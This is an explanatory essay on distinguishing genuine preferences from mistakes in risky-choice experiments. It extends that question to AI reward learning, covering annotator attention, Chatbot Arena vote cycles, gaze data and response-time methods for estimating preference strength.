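Bernheim and colleagues applied all three methods to two well-known patterns. In small-stakes risk aversion, people tend to take a sure amount over a gamble with a slightly higher average payment when only a few dollars are at stake. In the common ratio effect, people shift towards the riskier option when the experimenter cuts the chances of winning in both options by the same proportion.

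One of their tasks offered $23 for sure or an 80 percent chance of $30, which is worth $24 on average. Multiplying both chances by 0.2 gives a choice between a 20 percent chance of $23 and a 16 percent chance of $30. Someone who takes the $23 in the first task and the chance of $30 in the second shows the common ratio effect. Standard expected-utility theory rules out this pair of choices. If winning nothing has a utility of zero, taking the $23 implies that *u*(23) is greater than 0.8 × *u*(30), and multiplying both sides by 0.2 can't reverse the inequality.

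The main experiment had 999 participants, who each made 20 choices between two bags of colored tickets. In the risky tasks, the color of a randomly drawn ticket determined the prize. In the risk-free tasks, every ticket in a bag paid the same amount, but the screen sometimes showed that amount as a formula. The risk-free version of the first task above was a choice between $23 and 0.8 × $30, so anyone who took the $23 got a dollar less. The plainly stated amount was a dollar less than the alternative in about half the tasks and a dollar more in the rest. Someone who always took the larger average payment would therefore choose the plainly stated amount about half the time.

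As a comprehension check, participants filled in a table with the chance of drawing each color and the amount it paid. Some did this before each choice and others only after all their choices. Participants also rated their confidence in every choice from 0 to 100. The table below shows how often they took the sure or plainly stated amount. It also shows the size of the common ratio effect, which is how much less often they took the corresponding option once the experimenters scaled down the chances or payments.

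| Choices | Took the sure or plainly stated amount | Common ratio effect, in points |
|---|---|---|
| Risky, accurate table | 75% | 15 |
| Risky, inaccurate table | 67% | 8 |
| Risky, confidence of 50 or more | 78% | 19 |
| Risky, confidence below 50 | 43% | −15 |
| Risk-free, table filled in afterwards | 64% | 14 |

Both patterns were stronger among people who had described the options correctly, so the comprehension check provides no evidence that misunderstanding caused either one. If low confidence marks an improvable choice, most of the choices to discard are ones in which people took the gamble, and the remaining choices look more risk-averse. This is almost the opposite of what a critic of these patterns would expect. Pattern matching implies that both patterns are improvable, because both also appeared in tasks where they could only be errors.

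An analyst who used all three methods would have to discard cautious choices because of the matching results and many of the bold ones because of the confidence ratings. The methods might detect different errors, but Bernheim and colleagues first looked for flaws in each one.

### How many errors a comprehension check catches

The risk-free tasks have right answers, so they show how well the comprehension check works. The figures below are for people who filled in the table before choosing.

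| Per 1,000 risk-free choices | Right choice | Wrong choice |
|---|---|---|
| Accurate table | 745 | 27 |
| Inaccurate table | 149 | 79 |

People chose correctly in 97 percent of cases when they had filled in the table accurately and in 65 percent when they hadn't. The check is therefore informative, but it missed 27 of the 106 wrong choices, about a quarter, and flagged 149 correct ones. Bernheim and colleagues aren't troubled by these false alarms, because they think someone who misunderstands the options can choose correctly only by luck. But luck alone would make about half of the flagged choices correct, not 65 percent, so some of these people probably understood enough to choose well even though they filled in the table badly.

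Some people wrote down both payments correctly and then chose the smaller one. Bernheim and colleagues suggest that these people didn't trust their arithmetic. When only one option required a calculation, people who made this error chose the option that didn't 68 percent of the time. When both options required a calculation, they didn't clearly favor either.

The check probably misses more in risky tasks, where knowing the odds and prizes doesn't settle which option is better. Some people took the gamble when the sure amount was a dollar above the gamble's average payment, but took the sure amount when it was a dollar below. About 6 percent of pairs of choices reversed in this way, and in three-quarters of these the tables contained no errors. Some of these reversals may not be failures of the check, because being close to indifferent could also cause them.

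Asking more questions would not necessarily help. Getting a gamble's average payment wrong is an important misunderstanding for a person who cares about the average, but not for someone who looks only at the worst outcome. A check that asks everyone for the average will therefore flag people who understood everything they needed to make their choice.

Filling in the table can also change the choice. People who filled it in before choosing made errors in 11 percent of risk-free tasks, compared with 24 percent for those who filled it in afterwards. The two groups' risky choices barely differed, with 74 percent taking the sure amount in the first group and 76 percent in the second. The experimenters assigned people to the groups at random, so this is better evidence than the comparison of accurate and inaccurate tables that misunderstood odds and prizes don't cause small-stakes risk aversion.

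### What people mean by low confidence

A confidence rating identifies improvable choices only if people lower it because they think they may have chosen badly. Bernheim and colleagues tested whether they do by asking 600 new participants to make ten choices and then rate eight possible reasons for any lack of confidence. Four of the reasons, such as not understanding the options or relying on a shortcut, implied that the choice might be improvable. The other four, such as being nearly indifferent or not knowing how the chosen gamble would turn out, did not. The researchers explained the reasons through stories about a man choosing between two social events, to avoid suggesting answers. In a short test afterwards, 83 percent of participants classified at least three of four new examples correctly.

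| Top-rated reason, including ties | Risky choices | Risk-free choices |
|---|---|---|
| Implies a possibly improvable choice | 22% | 52% |

In risky tasks, the most common top-rated reason was the riskiness of the chosen option, at 50 percent of choices. A person can be certain that a gamble is right for her and still not know whether she will win. If she reports low confidence for that reason, an analyst who excludes the choice discards it because she took a risk. This would explain why the choices with low confidence ratings were so often gambles.

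The survey asked each person about up to three risky choices they were least confident in, as long as they rated their confidence below 100. It therefore included people who were 95 percent sure, and people with ratings below 50 may have had different reasons for being unsure. Still, the contrast with the risk-free tasks suggests that participants didn't simply avoid admitting to errors. A rating of 60 can mean doubt about one's reasoning in one kind of task and doubt about the outcome in another.

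Enke and Graeber object to this interpretation. Before people answer Enke and Graeber's question about certainty, they have to pass a check that distinguishes doubt about the decision from doubt about winning the money. Enke and Graeber also point out that the eight reasons left out the most natural one, that the person found it hard to work out which option she preferred. Participants explained their ratings perhaps 15 or 20 minutes after giving them, so they may have been guessing, as people often do when they explain a choice afterwards.

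Enke and Graeber repeated the survey with 206 participants and added a question about what people had meant. Not knowing what they would get was again the top-rated reason in about half the cases. In 74 percent of these, people said they had meant that not knowing the payment made them unsure which lottery they preferred, not just that they didn't know how much they would get. This suggests that most people had understood the original question, but it isn't conclusive, because the more popular answer includes the other one and sounds like a better reason for being unsure.

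Behavior also suggests that risk makes decisions harder. In an existing dataset, people faced the same choice between a lottery and a sure payment five times in a row. Across 948 such choices, people answered inconsistently more often when the lottery's outcome was more uncertain, with a correlation of 0.53.

Bernheim and colleagues had already tried Enke's wording and comprehension check with 349 people. The share of risky choices with a top-rated reason that implied improvability rose from 22 to 38 percent, so the wording may matter. But 81 percent of the choices still had a top-rated reason that did not imply it. Some choices count in both the 38 and the 81 percent because reasons tied for the top rating.

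If risk made the decision itself hard, we might expect people who took the sure amount to cite risk as a reason for doubt about as often as those who gambled. Bernheim and colleagues estimate that riskiness was the main reason for doubt in 50 percent of choices of the gamble but only 26 percent of choices of the sure amount. Strength of preference could also contribute to the low ratings, however. Most people in these experiments preferred the sure amount, so those who took the gamble were probably closer to indifference on average. Similarly, the less common choice was the slower one in Krajbich's experiments on generosity.

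It also fits this explanation that, in risky tasks, people with low confidence were more likely to change their choice when the sure amount changed by $2, as someone close to indifference would. By contrast, Enke and Graeber usually find that unsure people respond less, which they cite as evidence that people understand the question. Bernheim and colleagues also found that unsure people responded less in the risk-free tasks.

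Both sides agree that low confidence doesn't reliably identify improvable choices. Enke and Graeber say that, as far as they know, nobody had proposed it as a general test for mistakes, and accept that their own papers were sometimes imprecise about this. They had called the tendency to discount short delays in payment especially steeply a mistake, partly because of low confidence. But they also had three other kinds of evidence: people were inconsistent when they repeated the same choices, behaved similarly in comparable tasks with no delay, and showed more of the pattern when the problem was more complex.

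Researchers disagree more about which choices count as improvable. Enke and Graeber compare two people who want to maximize expected utility. One knows exactly how much she dislikes risk but can't work out which option suits her best, so a helper could clearly improve her choice. The other is unsure how much she dislikes risk but makes the best choice she can given that doubt. Enke and Graeber think a helper with the same information would choose as she did. But Bernheim's definition assumes the helper fully knows her aims, so the helper might choose differently. No real adviser has that knowledge, and if her preferences are truly vague, there may be nothing more to know.

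### What happens when people see that there is no risk

A different weakness of pattern matching is that people may confuse the matching task with the original, because the two have to look alike. Someone who thinks a risk-free bag is a lottery will apply her ordinary attitude to risk, so the same pattern will appear in both tasks. This would be an error in the risk-free task, but we could infer nothing from it about her risky choices.

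When people filled in the comprehension tables before choosing, they described a risk-free option as risky in about 12 percent of tasks. In those tasks, they took the plainly stated amount 71 percent of the time and showed a common ratio effect of 23 points. When they recognized that there was no risk, the figures were 53 percent and 4 points.

Further experiments made the absence of risk more obvious. One showed a reminder in a red box during every risk-free task. Another, with 1,200 people, used Oprea's format, in which the risky and risk-free tasks look the same but have different payment rules. Half the participants in that experiment also saw a reminder.

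| Condition | Took the sure or plain amount: risky | Risk-free | Common ratio effect: risky | Risk-free | Wrong choices, risk-free |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Table after choosing | 76% | 64% | 17 | 14 | 24% |
| Table before choosing | 74% | 55% | 15 | 6 | 11% |
| Reminder | 77% | 56% | 14 | 8 | 20% |
| Oprea's format | 78% | 60% | 14 | 4 | 31% |
| Oprea's format, reminder | 76% | 53% | 10 | 2 | 27% |

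The risky choices hardly changed, but the pattern in the risk-free tasks weakened. People still made many errors in Oprea's format, but with the reminder their errors were no longer biased much towards the plain amount. Confusion about risk therefore explains much of the original match.

In the first experiment with a reminder, 82 percent of people also said they had calculated in the risk-free tasks, compared with 48 percent in the risky ones. Those who calculated in the risk-free tasks took the plain amount in only 55 percent of them, but still took the sure amount in 78 percent of the risky tasks, so a habit of miscalculating can't easily explain their caution in the risky tasks.

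Part of the remaining pattern seems to come from people avoiding options that require arithmetic. In an experiment with 375 people, the researchers varied which risk-free option appeared as a formula. When the second option paid more, people chose it 93 percent of the time if only the first required a calculation, and 84 percent if only the second did. Bernheim and colleagues don't think this implies that the risky choices are improvable. But a gamble is also harder to value than a sure amount, and someone who avoids options for that reason will look risk-averse. She will look less risk-averse when both options are gambles, which produces a common ratio effect. Their experiments make confusion a good explanation of the matching results, but don't show that risky choices are free of such avoidance.

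### Oprea's reply to the charge of confusion

Oprea had already faced a similar objection. Wu (2025), in *Comment on Oprea's latest AER paper*, announced a reanalysis with Daniel Banki, Uri Simonsohn and Robert Walatka that attributed the original findings to a confusing design. About 75 percent of Oprea's participants had made at least one error in the training questions. Among those who made none, the median valuation of mirrors was at or near the correct amount, while that of lotteries still showed the familiar pattern.

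Oprea (2025), in *Initial Reply to Banki, Simonsohn, Walatka and Wu (2025)*, answers that this result depends on using the median. Among people who made no training errors, the average valuation of mirrors still deviated from the correct amount in the usual direction in every task. About three-quarters of valuation errors went in that direction, both in this group and in the full sample. Oprea also argues that the training questions were meant to teach the payment rule and did so, since the error rate on mirrors fell by more than half by the last question. People who made more training errors showed more of the pattern in both lotteries and mirrors. Oprea takes this as a sign of low effort, because confusing mirrors with lotteries shouldn't affect how people value lotteries.

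Bernheim and colleagues tested these arguments on their own data. People who had made errors about the risk-free tasks in training later described such tasks as risky 27 percent of the time, compared with 5 percent for the others, even though the researchers had corrected their errors, so correction doesn't reliably remove the confusion. People with no training errors also took the sure amount in risky tasks slightly more often than those who had made errors (77 percent versus 71 percent), whereas Oprea's low-effort explanation implies they would show less of the pattern.

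These results weaken Oprea's explanation without refuting it. Bernheim and colleagues studied choices between two options, while Oprea asked people for valuations, and careless valuations tend to be nearer the middle of the range. On a scale from zero to $25, people can undervalue a set of boxes worth $22.50 by much more than they can overvalue it, so carelessness will make them undervalue it whether or not there is risk. Oprea accepts that such errors may cause the results and counts them as responses to complexity.

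Oprea also says that the argument never depended on people treating lotteries and mirrors identically. It relies mainly on the correlation between each person's deviations in the two versions, which was about as strong among people who had made no training errors. That correlation is better evidence than similar averages, but it doesn't show how much of a person's caution with lotteries is an error. Some of the correlation could also still come from people who passed the training questions and later forgot which rule applied. In *Reply to Data Colada*, a short response to a blog post by Simonsohn, Oprea denies rejecting prospect theory and says the dispute is about what the theory describes. If it describes how people simplify hard valuations, it can predict their choices well without revealing how much risk they would want to take.

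### Asking a narrower question

Bernheim and colleagues suggest that confidence ratings might work better if they were about a particular source of doubt. A pension provider could ask the worker how sure she is that she understood the fees, rather than how sure she is of her choice. If she says she isn't sure, the provider can justify excluding her choice without referring to how risky her plan is. Asking workers what the fee is would also identify those who are confident but wrong.

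The provider could then explain the fees and let her choose again. But if she answers correctly and is sure she understood, yet still doubts her choice, she may be close to indifferent or worried about the stock market, and neither is a reason to choose for her.

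## What annotators' comparisons hide from a reward model

A pension provider can ask a worker whether she understood the fees, but AI developers often record only which of two answers an annotator picked. If annotators split evenly, a reward model trained on their choices gives both answers about the same score. Equal scores are right if the answers are equally good. But annotators might also split evenly because one answer gives a wrong drug dose in an otherwise fluent paragraph and most of them missed it.

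Xing (2026), in *Attention-Limited Reward Learning*, describes the first kind of comparison as hard because close and the second as hard because hidden. In Xing's model, the log odds of choosing one answer over another are

log odds = *η* + *β* × *Δ*.

Here *Δ* is the true value gap, the difference the annotator would find if she took in everything relevant. The multiplier *β* ≥ 0 is her attention, which can vary between comparisons. The default *η* is a pull towards one answer caused by its position, its format or her expectations. The ordinary logit model assumes that *η* is 0 and *β* is the same in every comparison.

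A gap of 0.1 with an attention of 1 and a gap of 2 with an attention of 0.05 both give log odds of 0.1, so 52.5 percent of annotators choose the better answer. Low attention also makes labels much less informative. Suppose a developer knows that the gap is 2 and that there is no default, and wants to identify the better answer with at most a 5 percent chance of error. By Xing's lower bound, this takes at least two labels if attention is 1 and at least 325 if it is 0.05. When attention is low, halving it roughly quadruples the number of labels required, and when it is zero, the labels contain no information about value.

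### Why more choices don't help

Xing proves that choices alone can't separate the default, attention and value. The proof works by construction, like Armstrong and Mindermann's. Take the observed log odds for every pair of answers, then make up any values for the answers and any attention levels that aren't negative. For each pair, set the default to

*η* = observed log odds − *β* × (made-up value gap).

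The model now reproduces every choice probability exactly, so collecting more choices could not refute the made-up values. The table shows four explanations for one answer winning 60 percent of the time (log odds of 0.41).

| Explanation for a 60 percent win rate | Default | Attention | Value gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slightly better, and annotators can see it | 0 | 1 | 0.41 |
| Much better, but the difference is mostly hidden | 0 | 0.1 | 4.05 |
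| Worse, but better presented | 1.41 | 1 | −1 |
| Nobody examined the content | 0.41 | 0 | Anything |

Ruling out defaults removes the last two rows. The majority then always favors the better answer, but the size of the gap between the answers remains unknown, because a different level of attention for each pair can account for gaps of any size.

### Three correct majorities and a wrong ranking

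A standard reward model can even rank answers in the wrong order. In Xing's example, answers A, B and C have true values of 2, 1 and 0, and there are no defaults. As an illustration, suppose B and C are nearly identical except that C contains an obvious mistake, while A takes a different and better approach whose advantages are hard to see. Annotators compare each pair equally often.

| Pair | True gap | Attention | First answer wins | Fitted model predicts |
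|---|---|---|---|---|
| A against B | 1 | 0.4 | 60% | 47% |
| A against C | 2 | 0.2 | 60% | 73% |
| B against C | 1 | 2 | 88% | 75% |

The majority prefers the better answer in every pair, yet the fitted scores wrongly put B first, with 1.11 for B, 0.98 for A and 0 for C. When annotators compare all pairs equally often, the logit model ranks answers by their total wins. Per 100 comparisons of each pair, A wins 60 + 60 = 120 times and B wins 40 + 88 = 128 times. B comes first because annotators easily spotted what was wrong with C when they compared it with B. More labels in the same proportions would only confirm the wrong ranking, but changing how often annotators see each pair could change the ranking.

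These choices do show a sign of distortion. In a logit model, the log odds of A over C must equal the log odds of A over B plus those of B over C, but here the first is 0.4 and the sum is 0.4 + 2 = 2.4. Xing shows that a single score per answer can fit the data exactly only if the log odds around every loop of comparisons, such as A over B, B over C and C over A, add up to zero. Attention that is the same for every pair passes this test because it only rescales the scores. A default that attaches to the answers themselves, such as a liking for bullet points, also passes, so passing doesn't show that the scores measure value.

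### Cycles in Chatbot Arena votes

Xing applied the loop test to votes from Chatbot Arena, a website where people compare the answers of two anonymous chatbots. Dropping ties and rarely compared pairs left 15,001 votes on 74 pairs of models. The part of the log odds that no set of scores could fit made up 4.2 percent of their total variation. In simulations where the logit model was true, sampling noise alone produced an average of 2.5 percent, and more than 3.5 percent in only one simulation in twenty.

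This is good evidence that one score per model is not quite right, but the misfit is small. After correcting for noise, Xing estimates the loss at about 0.0013 bits per comparison, whereas a yes-or-no vote can carry up to one bit. The result also weakens if ties count as half a win for each side (*p* = 0.06). The excess was largest for coding prompts and absent for mathematical ones. Xing considers this ordering suggestive because code is hard to evaluate, but mathematics is also hard to evaluate.

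Xing accepts that the cycles don't prove that limited attention is the cause, because pooling different voters or prompts can also produce them. Suppose everyone pays full attention and favors B over C by 2 in log odds, but half the voters favor A over B by 2 and the other half favor B over A by 2. Overall, A and B tie and B beats C 88 percent of the time, so the logit model implies that A should also beat C 88 percent of the time. But A wins 98 percent of the first group's votes against C and 50 percent of the second's, or 74 percent overall.

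The website also determines which models are compared with each other, and *The Leaderboard Illusion* (2025) examines how violations of the logit model's assumptions affect the rankings' reliability.

A much larger analysis, *Similar Models, Broken Odds* (Bakshi, Bose and colleagues, 2026), used 1.8 million Arena votes and found that when two models are related, people prefer the higher-scoring one more often than the scores imply. The log odds were 1.37 times as large as predicted between versions of one model, and 1.26 times as large between sizes of one generation. For example, Llama 3 70B beat the smaller Llama 3 model in 64.7 percent of their decisive votes, while their results against other models implied 60.3 percent.

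Bakshi and colleagues see this as evidence against Xing's account, because limited attention should make pairs that are hard to tell apart look less decisive. Their finding counts against the idea that similarity hides differences, but it doesn't refute Xing's equation, because attention could be higher for near-copies, as it was for B and C above. Someone reading two almost identical answers can go straight to the few places where they differ. But if the attention term can rise or fall to fit any pair, it explains little until somebody measures attention separately.

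Voters called a tie in 44 percent of votes between versions of one model and 35 percent of votes between unrelated models, so dropping ties may leave mainly the votes in which people noticed a difference. When Bakshi and colleagues included all the ties in their model, the figure for versions fell from 1.37 to 1.21, but the figure for sizes hardly changed. They also can't rule out that voters differ in how much they like traits that related models share.

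Neither analysis shows that reward models are wrong to the same degree. An Arena score pools a model's answers to many prompts, whereas a reward model scores one answer to one prompt, which removes one source of pooling. Even on the Arena, correcting for related models barely changed the order of the leaderboard.

### What a response time adds in a perceptual task

Xing uses an experiment that Gabriela Tavares, Pietro Perona and Antonio Rangel published in 2017 to argue that response times can supply information that choices lack. In 31,854 trials, 25 people judged which of two tilted bars was closer to a target angle. The experimenters set the difference in closeness, from three steps in favor of one bar to three steps in favor of the other, so the true difference was known. Each additional step raised the log odds of a correct choice by 0.45 for the least sensitive person and 2.70 for the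 most sensitive.

A single choice carried 0.33 bits of information about the gap's size and direction together, but only 0.0001 bits about its size alone. The response time carried 0.035 bits about the size. People took an average of 2.2 seconds when the bars were equally close and 1.4 seconds when the gap was largest.

The contrast is smaller than it looks. The better bar was equally likely to be on either side, so a single choice of left or right could give almost no information about the size of the gap. Many choices about the same pair do give some, since a 90 percent majority implies a larger product of attention and value than a 60 percent one. Identifying which of the four sizes applied takes up to two bits, and one response time supplies only about 2 percent of that. But annotators often see a pair only once, so even this small amount of information about size helps.

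Gaze behaved more like a default. For a given gap, looking at one bar for a second longer than the other went with a 0.91 increase in the log odds of choosing it, about four-fifths of the average effect of a full step. If the bars were equally good, people would choose the one they looked at for a second longer 71 percent of the time. Xing notes that people may also look at a bar because they are about to choose it, as in the snack experiments.

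### Whether time can expose a hidden difference

Xing concludes that response time can separate a near-tie from a large gap that annotators failed to resolve. The experiment doesn't test this, because both bars were in plain view and no trial hid a large gap. In a drift-diffusion model, the most natural place for attention is as a multiplier on the drift:

*v* = *β* × *Δ*.

Choices and response times together then identify the drift and the boundary, but they identify only the product of attention and value, not each separately. The table uses the drift-diffusion model's formulas for choices and response times.

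| Comparison | True gap | Attention | Drift | Boundary | Picks the better answer | Mean time |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clear difference | 2 | 1 | 2 | 1 | 98% | 0.48 |
| Close answers | 0.1 | 1 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Hidden difference, keeps reading | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 1 | 55% | 1.00 |
| Hidden difference, gives up early | 2 | 0.05 | 0.1 | 0.3 | 51% | 0.09 |
| Missed flaw, flawed answer better written | 2 | 0.05 | −1 | 1 | 12% | 0.76 |

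The second and third rows have the same drift and boundary, so their entire distributions of response times are identical, not just their averages. A developer who sees slow, evenly split responses can therefore infer that the drift is small, but can't tell whether the answers are close in quality or the difference between them is hidden from the annotators.

In the fourth row, the annotator senses that more reading won't help and picks a response sooner than she would if the difference were obvious. Gonçalves (2024), in *Speed, Accuracy, and Complexity*, derives this pattern from a model in which people decide when to stop gathering costly information. In the model, harder problems take longer if the stopping rule is fixed. But if people can see how hard a problem is and adjust to it, they spend longest on problems of middling difficulty and decide quickly on both very easy and very hard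 ones. A method that treats a fast choice as a strong preference would then give most weight to annotators who gave up. Detecting the small drift would take many repetitions of the pair, enough to show that the choices split almost evenly.

The last row is worse because the annotator doesn't notice the wrong dose, and the flawed answer's polished style adds −1.1 to the drift. She chooses that answer fairly quickly and consistently, so repeating the comparison only strengthens the impression that she prefers it. Strong expectations can have a similar effect. In *Optimal Dynamic Allocation of Attention* (2018), a decision-maker with a more extreme initial belief gives up accuracy for speed, as might an annotator who assumes the longer answer is better. In real annotation data, *ResponseRank* (2025) found that response time was a weak signal of preference strength, possibly because some fast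 annotators were careless.

### Recorded gaze and synthetic gaze

A record of where annotators looked could show whether they ever reached the sentence with the wrong dose. *Seeing Eye to AI* (Lopez-Cardona, Segura and colleagues, 2024), the best-known attempt to use gaze in a reward model, uses predicted gaze instead. In its system, GazeReward, a separate program predicts from the text how long readers would dwell on each word, and the reward model receives these predictions along with the text. The researchers tried two existing prediction programs, which others had trained on recordings of people reading English texts. They did not track the eyes of anyone judging answers.

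GazeReward predicted human preferences better than the same reward models without the synthetic gaze. Its best versions raised accuracy from about 66 percent to 70–72 percent on one set of human comparisons, and from about 54 percent to 59–62 percent on another. These figures slightly overstate the improvement, because they come from the best of several versions and each test set had only about 400 examples.

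The synthetic gaze is calculated entirely from the text, so it can't show what a particular annotator noticed. If two annotators read the same answer and only one sees the wrong dose, the predicted eye movements are the same for both. The gain must come from making some property of the text, such as how hard it is to read, easier for the reward model to use.

Real eye movements differ from synthetic ones. Lopez-Cardona, Idesis and colleagues (2025), in *OASST-ETC Dataset*, tracked the eyes of 24 people in a laboratory as they read pairs of chatbot answers and chose between them. The readers spent about 0.2 standard deviations longer per word on rejected answers than on preferred ones. With synthetic gaze for the same answers, the difference in total reading time per word shrank to 0.12. When the researchers kept only the answers with unanimous annotations, the difference was 0.26 in the recorded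 data but no longer detectable in the synthetic data.

Readers here spent longer on the rejected responses, whereas people choosing between snacks tended to choose the one they looked at longer. A reader may spend an extra second on a sentence because it confused her and she missed the point, or because she noticed an error in it. The link to choice is also indirect, because the "preferred" and "rejected" labels come from the original dataset and not from the people whose eyes the researchers tracked.

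In *Your Mouse and Eyes Secretly Leak Your Preference*, Chang, Gomez and colleagues (2026) tracked the mouse movements and, by webcam, the gaze of online workers who questioned chatbots about topics they didn't know well. Across 695 comparisons, a model with this information predicted the worker's preferred answer 64 percent of the time, compared with about 55 percent for models given only the text. Mouse movements helped more than gaze, partly because people have to scroll through long answers. The researchers selected the most useful measurements using all the data before testing, which may have inflated the result.

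These accuracy figures all measure how well a model reproduces people's choices, including the distorted ones. Chang and colleagues found that some users barely read the answers. Suppose such a user skips the paragraph containing the wrong dose and picks that answer. A model given her gaze data can use the skipped paragraph to predict her choice more accurately, and will then score the wrong answer higher. To correct the distortion, a developer would instead have to use the same recording to decide when to give her choice less weight or ask her to read the paragraph and choose again. None of the three studies tests whether gaze data can correct choices in this way.

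### Estimating what people overlook

Researchers can also infer a person's attention from their behavior if they know the person's goals. *Estimating cognitive biases with attention-aware inverse planning* (Banerjee, Cornelisse and colleagues, 2025) models a driver who plans with a simplified picture of the road that leaves out some of the objects on it. The driver tends to pick a picture that leads to a good plan and contains few objects, but also has a bias towards or against noticing each type of object. A driver who tends to ignore ice will drive straight over it and risk sliding into a parked car. The method finds the biases that make the observed routes most likely.

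In a grid world with 1,000 simulated drivers, the method recovered the biases about ice and traffic cones well. It was less accurate for parked cars, because hitting one carries such a large penalty that drivers usually attend to them whatever their bias. It also worked for simulated drivers in ten scenes from real traffic, using 12 minutes of driving each. A standard method that assumed full attention and attributed driving over ice to a preference for ice fitted the behavior poorly.

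Banerjee and colleagues avoid the identification problem by specifying what the drivers want, and they haven't yet tested their method on human drivers. A reward model has to learn what people want, so it needs some comparisons in which the developer already knows the answer. Shah, Gundotra and colleagues (2019) tried this approach in *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases*, using simulated agents moving around a grid. They first learned the agents' biases from tasks with known rewards, then used those biases to infer the rewards in other tasks. Learning the biases could work better than assuming the wrong ones, but the neural network that learned them introduced errors that outweighed the benefit.

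The idea is easier to apply to annotators. A developer could plant wrong doses in copies of some good answers and see how often annotators prefer the originals. If they do so only 55 percent of the time, they are paying little attention to doses, and an even split between two other medical answers is weak evidence that those answers are equally good. This assumes that annotators notice planted errors about as often as natural ones, which is doubtful if the planted errors are cruder.

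Changing what annotators pay attention to while keeping the answers the same would be a more direct test. Suppose annotators split 52 to 48 when they work alone, and 85 to 15 when software lists the factual claims in both answers and links to a source for each. Then the annotators working alone probably missed a difference in quality. If the split stays near even and the same help exposes planted errors, the answers are probably close in quality. The help has to treat both answers alike, since pointing out the flaws of only one would itself bias the comparison. Showing each pair in both orders would also cancel any effect of position, but not the effect of a polished style, which stays with the answer in either order.

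Developers can also ask annotators to mark what they liked and disliked. In *Fine-Tuning LLMs with Fine-Grained Human Feedback on Text Spans* (2025), this took 455 seconds per pair, compared with 419 for a plain comparison. A mark on the wrong dose shows that the annotator noticed it. A missing mark is harder to interpret, because she may have seen the dose and thought it was right. In that case, she needs medical knowledge more than attention.

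## Adding response times to AI preference learning

When annotators see a difference between two answers, a reward model could use their response times to estimate how large it is, but response times can't show whether an even split between annotators hides a real difference. Since 2024, several teams have developed methods for making this estimate. The methods all treat faster choices as signs of stronger preferences, but they differ in the exact relationship they assume between speed and strength, and in whose choices they average.

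### Choosing which comparisons to ask

*Enhancing Preference-based Linear Bandits via Human Response Time* (Li, Zhang and colleagues, 2024) studies a system that tries to identify which option a person likes best within a fixed amount of time. The system shows her two options, records which one she chooses and how long she takes, and then selects the next pair. When the time runs out, it has to identify her favorite.

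Their motivating example is an online shop where shoppers skip nearly every recommendation. Their choices therefore barely distinguish a product they find slightly too expensive from one they would never buy. But shoppers tend to be faster to skip a product they would never buy.

Li and colleagues assume a drift-diffusion model in which each option's value is a weighted sum of its features. For each pair of options, the system divides the mean choice by the mean time, then fits the feature weights to these ratios by ordinary linear regression. This recovers the weights only relative to the boundary, which is enough to rank the options. After each round, the system drops the options with the lowest estimated values and uses the remaining time on the others.

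In simulations that used three sets of human data, adding response times significantly reduced how often the system selected the wrong option. Response times helped most when preferences were strong, and added little but did no harm when preferences were weak.

This setup suits a shop better than a language model developer. It involves asking one person the same question several times and knowing how long she takes just to perceive the options. Developers usually collect only one judgment of each pair, from whichever annotator is available.

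### Why one-sided choices say little about large preferences

Sawarni, Sarmasarkar and Syrgkanis (2025), in *Preference Learning with Response Time*, drop the need to choose the questions or repeat them. They also explain mathematically why times help most with strong preferences. Suppose an annotator has a boundary of 1, and a developer wants to estimate her drift *v* for one pair of answers with a standard error of 0.1. Their formulas imply that this takes about

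100 × cosh²(*v*) comparisons from choices alone,

100 × *v* / tanh(*v*) comparisons from choices and times.

The hyperbolic cosine, cosh, grows exponentially, whereas the second formula grows roughly in line with *v*.

| Drift | Picks the better answer | Mean time | Comparisons needed, choices only | Comparisons needed, choices and times |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 50% | 1.00 | 100 | 100 |
| 1 | 88% | 0.76 | 240 | 130 |
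| 2 | 98.2% | 0.48 | 1,400 | 210 |
| 3 | 99.75% | 0.33 | 10,000 | 300 |
| 4 | 99.97% | 0.25 | 75,000 | 400 |

With a drift of 3, the annotator picks the worse answer about once in 400 comparisons, and with a drift of 4 about once in 3,000. A developer who records only choices has to rely on these rare errors to distinguish the two drifts. Every response time helps distinguish them, because the mean falls from 0.33 to 0.25. Each extra unit of drift therefore multiplies the number of comparisons required by about seven with choices alone, but adds only about a hundred if the developer also records times. Sawarni and colleagues prove this change from exponential to polynomial error for rewards that are weighted sums of features.

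One-sided comparisons are also quick. In this model, the information that a choice and its response time give about the drift is proportional to the response time, so a minute of one-sided comparisons gives as much information as a minute of close ones, not counting time spent reading.

The exponential penalty is a worst case, because a reward model can infer large gaps from small ones. If annotators slightly prefer A to B, B to C and C to D, the logit model adds up the three gaps to estimate the gap between A and D. When the comparisons range evenly from ties to large gaps, the variance of the choice-only estimate grows roughly with the cube of the reward size, not exponentially. Response times still help, but a developer with plenty of close comparisons gains much less from them than the table suggests.

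### A loss function that tolerates bad guesses about time

When annotators see each pair only once, a developer has no mean time to divide by. The obvious solution is to train a second model to predict the mean time *t* for each pair from the answers themselves. The reward model then chooses the reward gap *r* that minimizes the average of

(*Y* − *r* × *t*)²,

where *Y* is +1 or −1 depending on which answer the annotator picked. But if the predicted time is too high, the reward gap comes out too low by the same proportion.

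Sawarni and colleagues correct for this with the time *T* that the annotator actually took and a rough first estimate *r*₀ of the reward gap, which can come from an ordinary logit model. Their loss is the average of

(*Y* − (*T* − *t*) × *r*₀ − *r* × *t*)².

Suppose the true gap is 2, so that the mean choice is 0.964 and the mean time 0.482. The rough estimate is 1.6, which is 20 percent too low, and the predicted time is 0.6. The obvious method gives 0.964 / 0.6 = 1.61, also about 20 percent too low. The corrected loss gives

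1.6 + (2 − 1.6) × 0.482 / 0.6 = 1.92,

which is only 4 percent too low. The remaining error is the product of the two original errors, so it shrinks quickly as either guess improves. Statisticians call a loss with this property Neyman-orthogonal. Sawarni and colleagues also derive a version for an unknown boundary, which recovers the reward gap relative to the boundary.

They tested that version on simulated data from 2,000 pairs, with boundaries from 0.5 to 2.5. At the highest boundary, the mean squared error of the estimated rewards was 20.2 for the logit model, 13.2 for the obvious method and 10.1 for the corrected loss. The reward lost by picking the wrong option fell from 0.376 with the logit model to 0.317 with the obvious method, but only to 0.309 with the corrected loss. Using response times therefore improved decisions noticeably, and the correction mostly improved the estimates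 of reward size.

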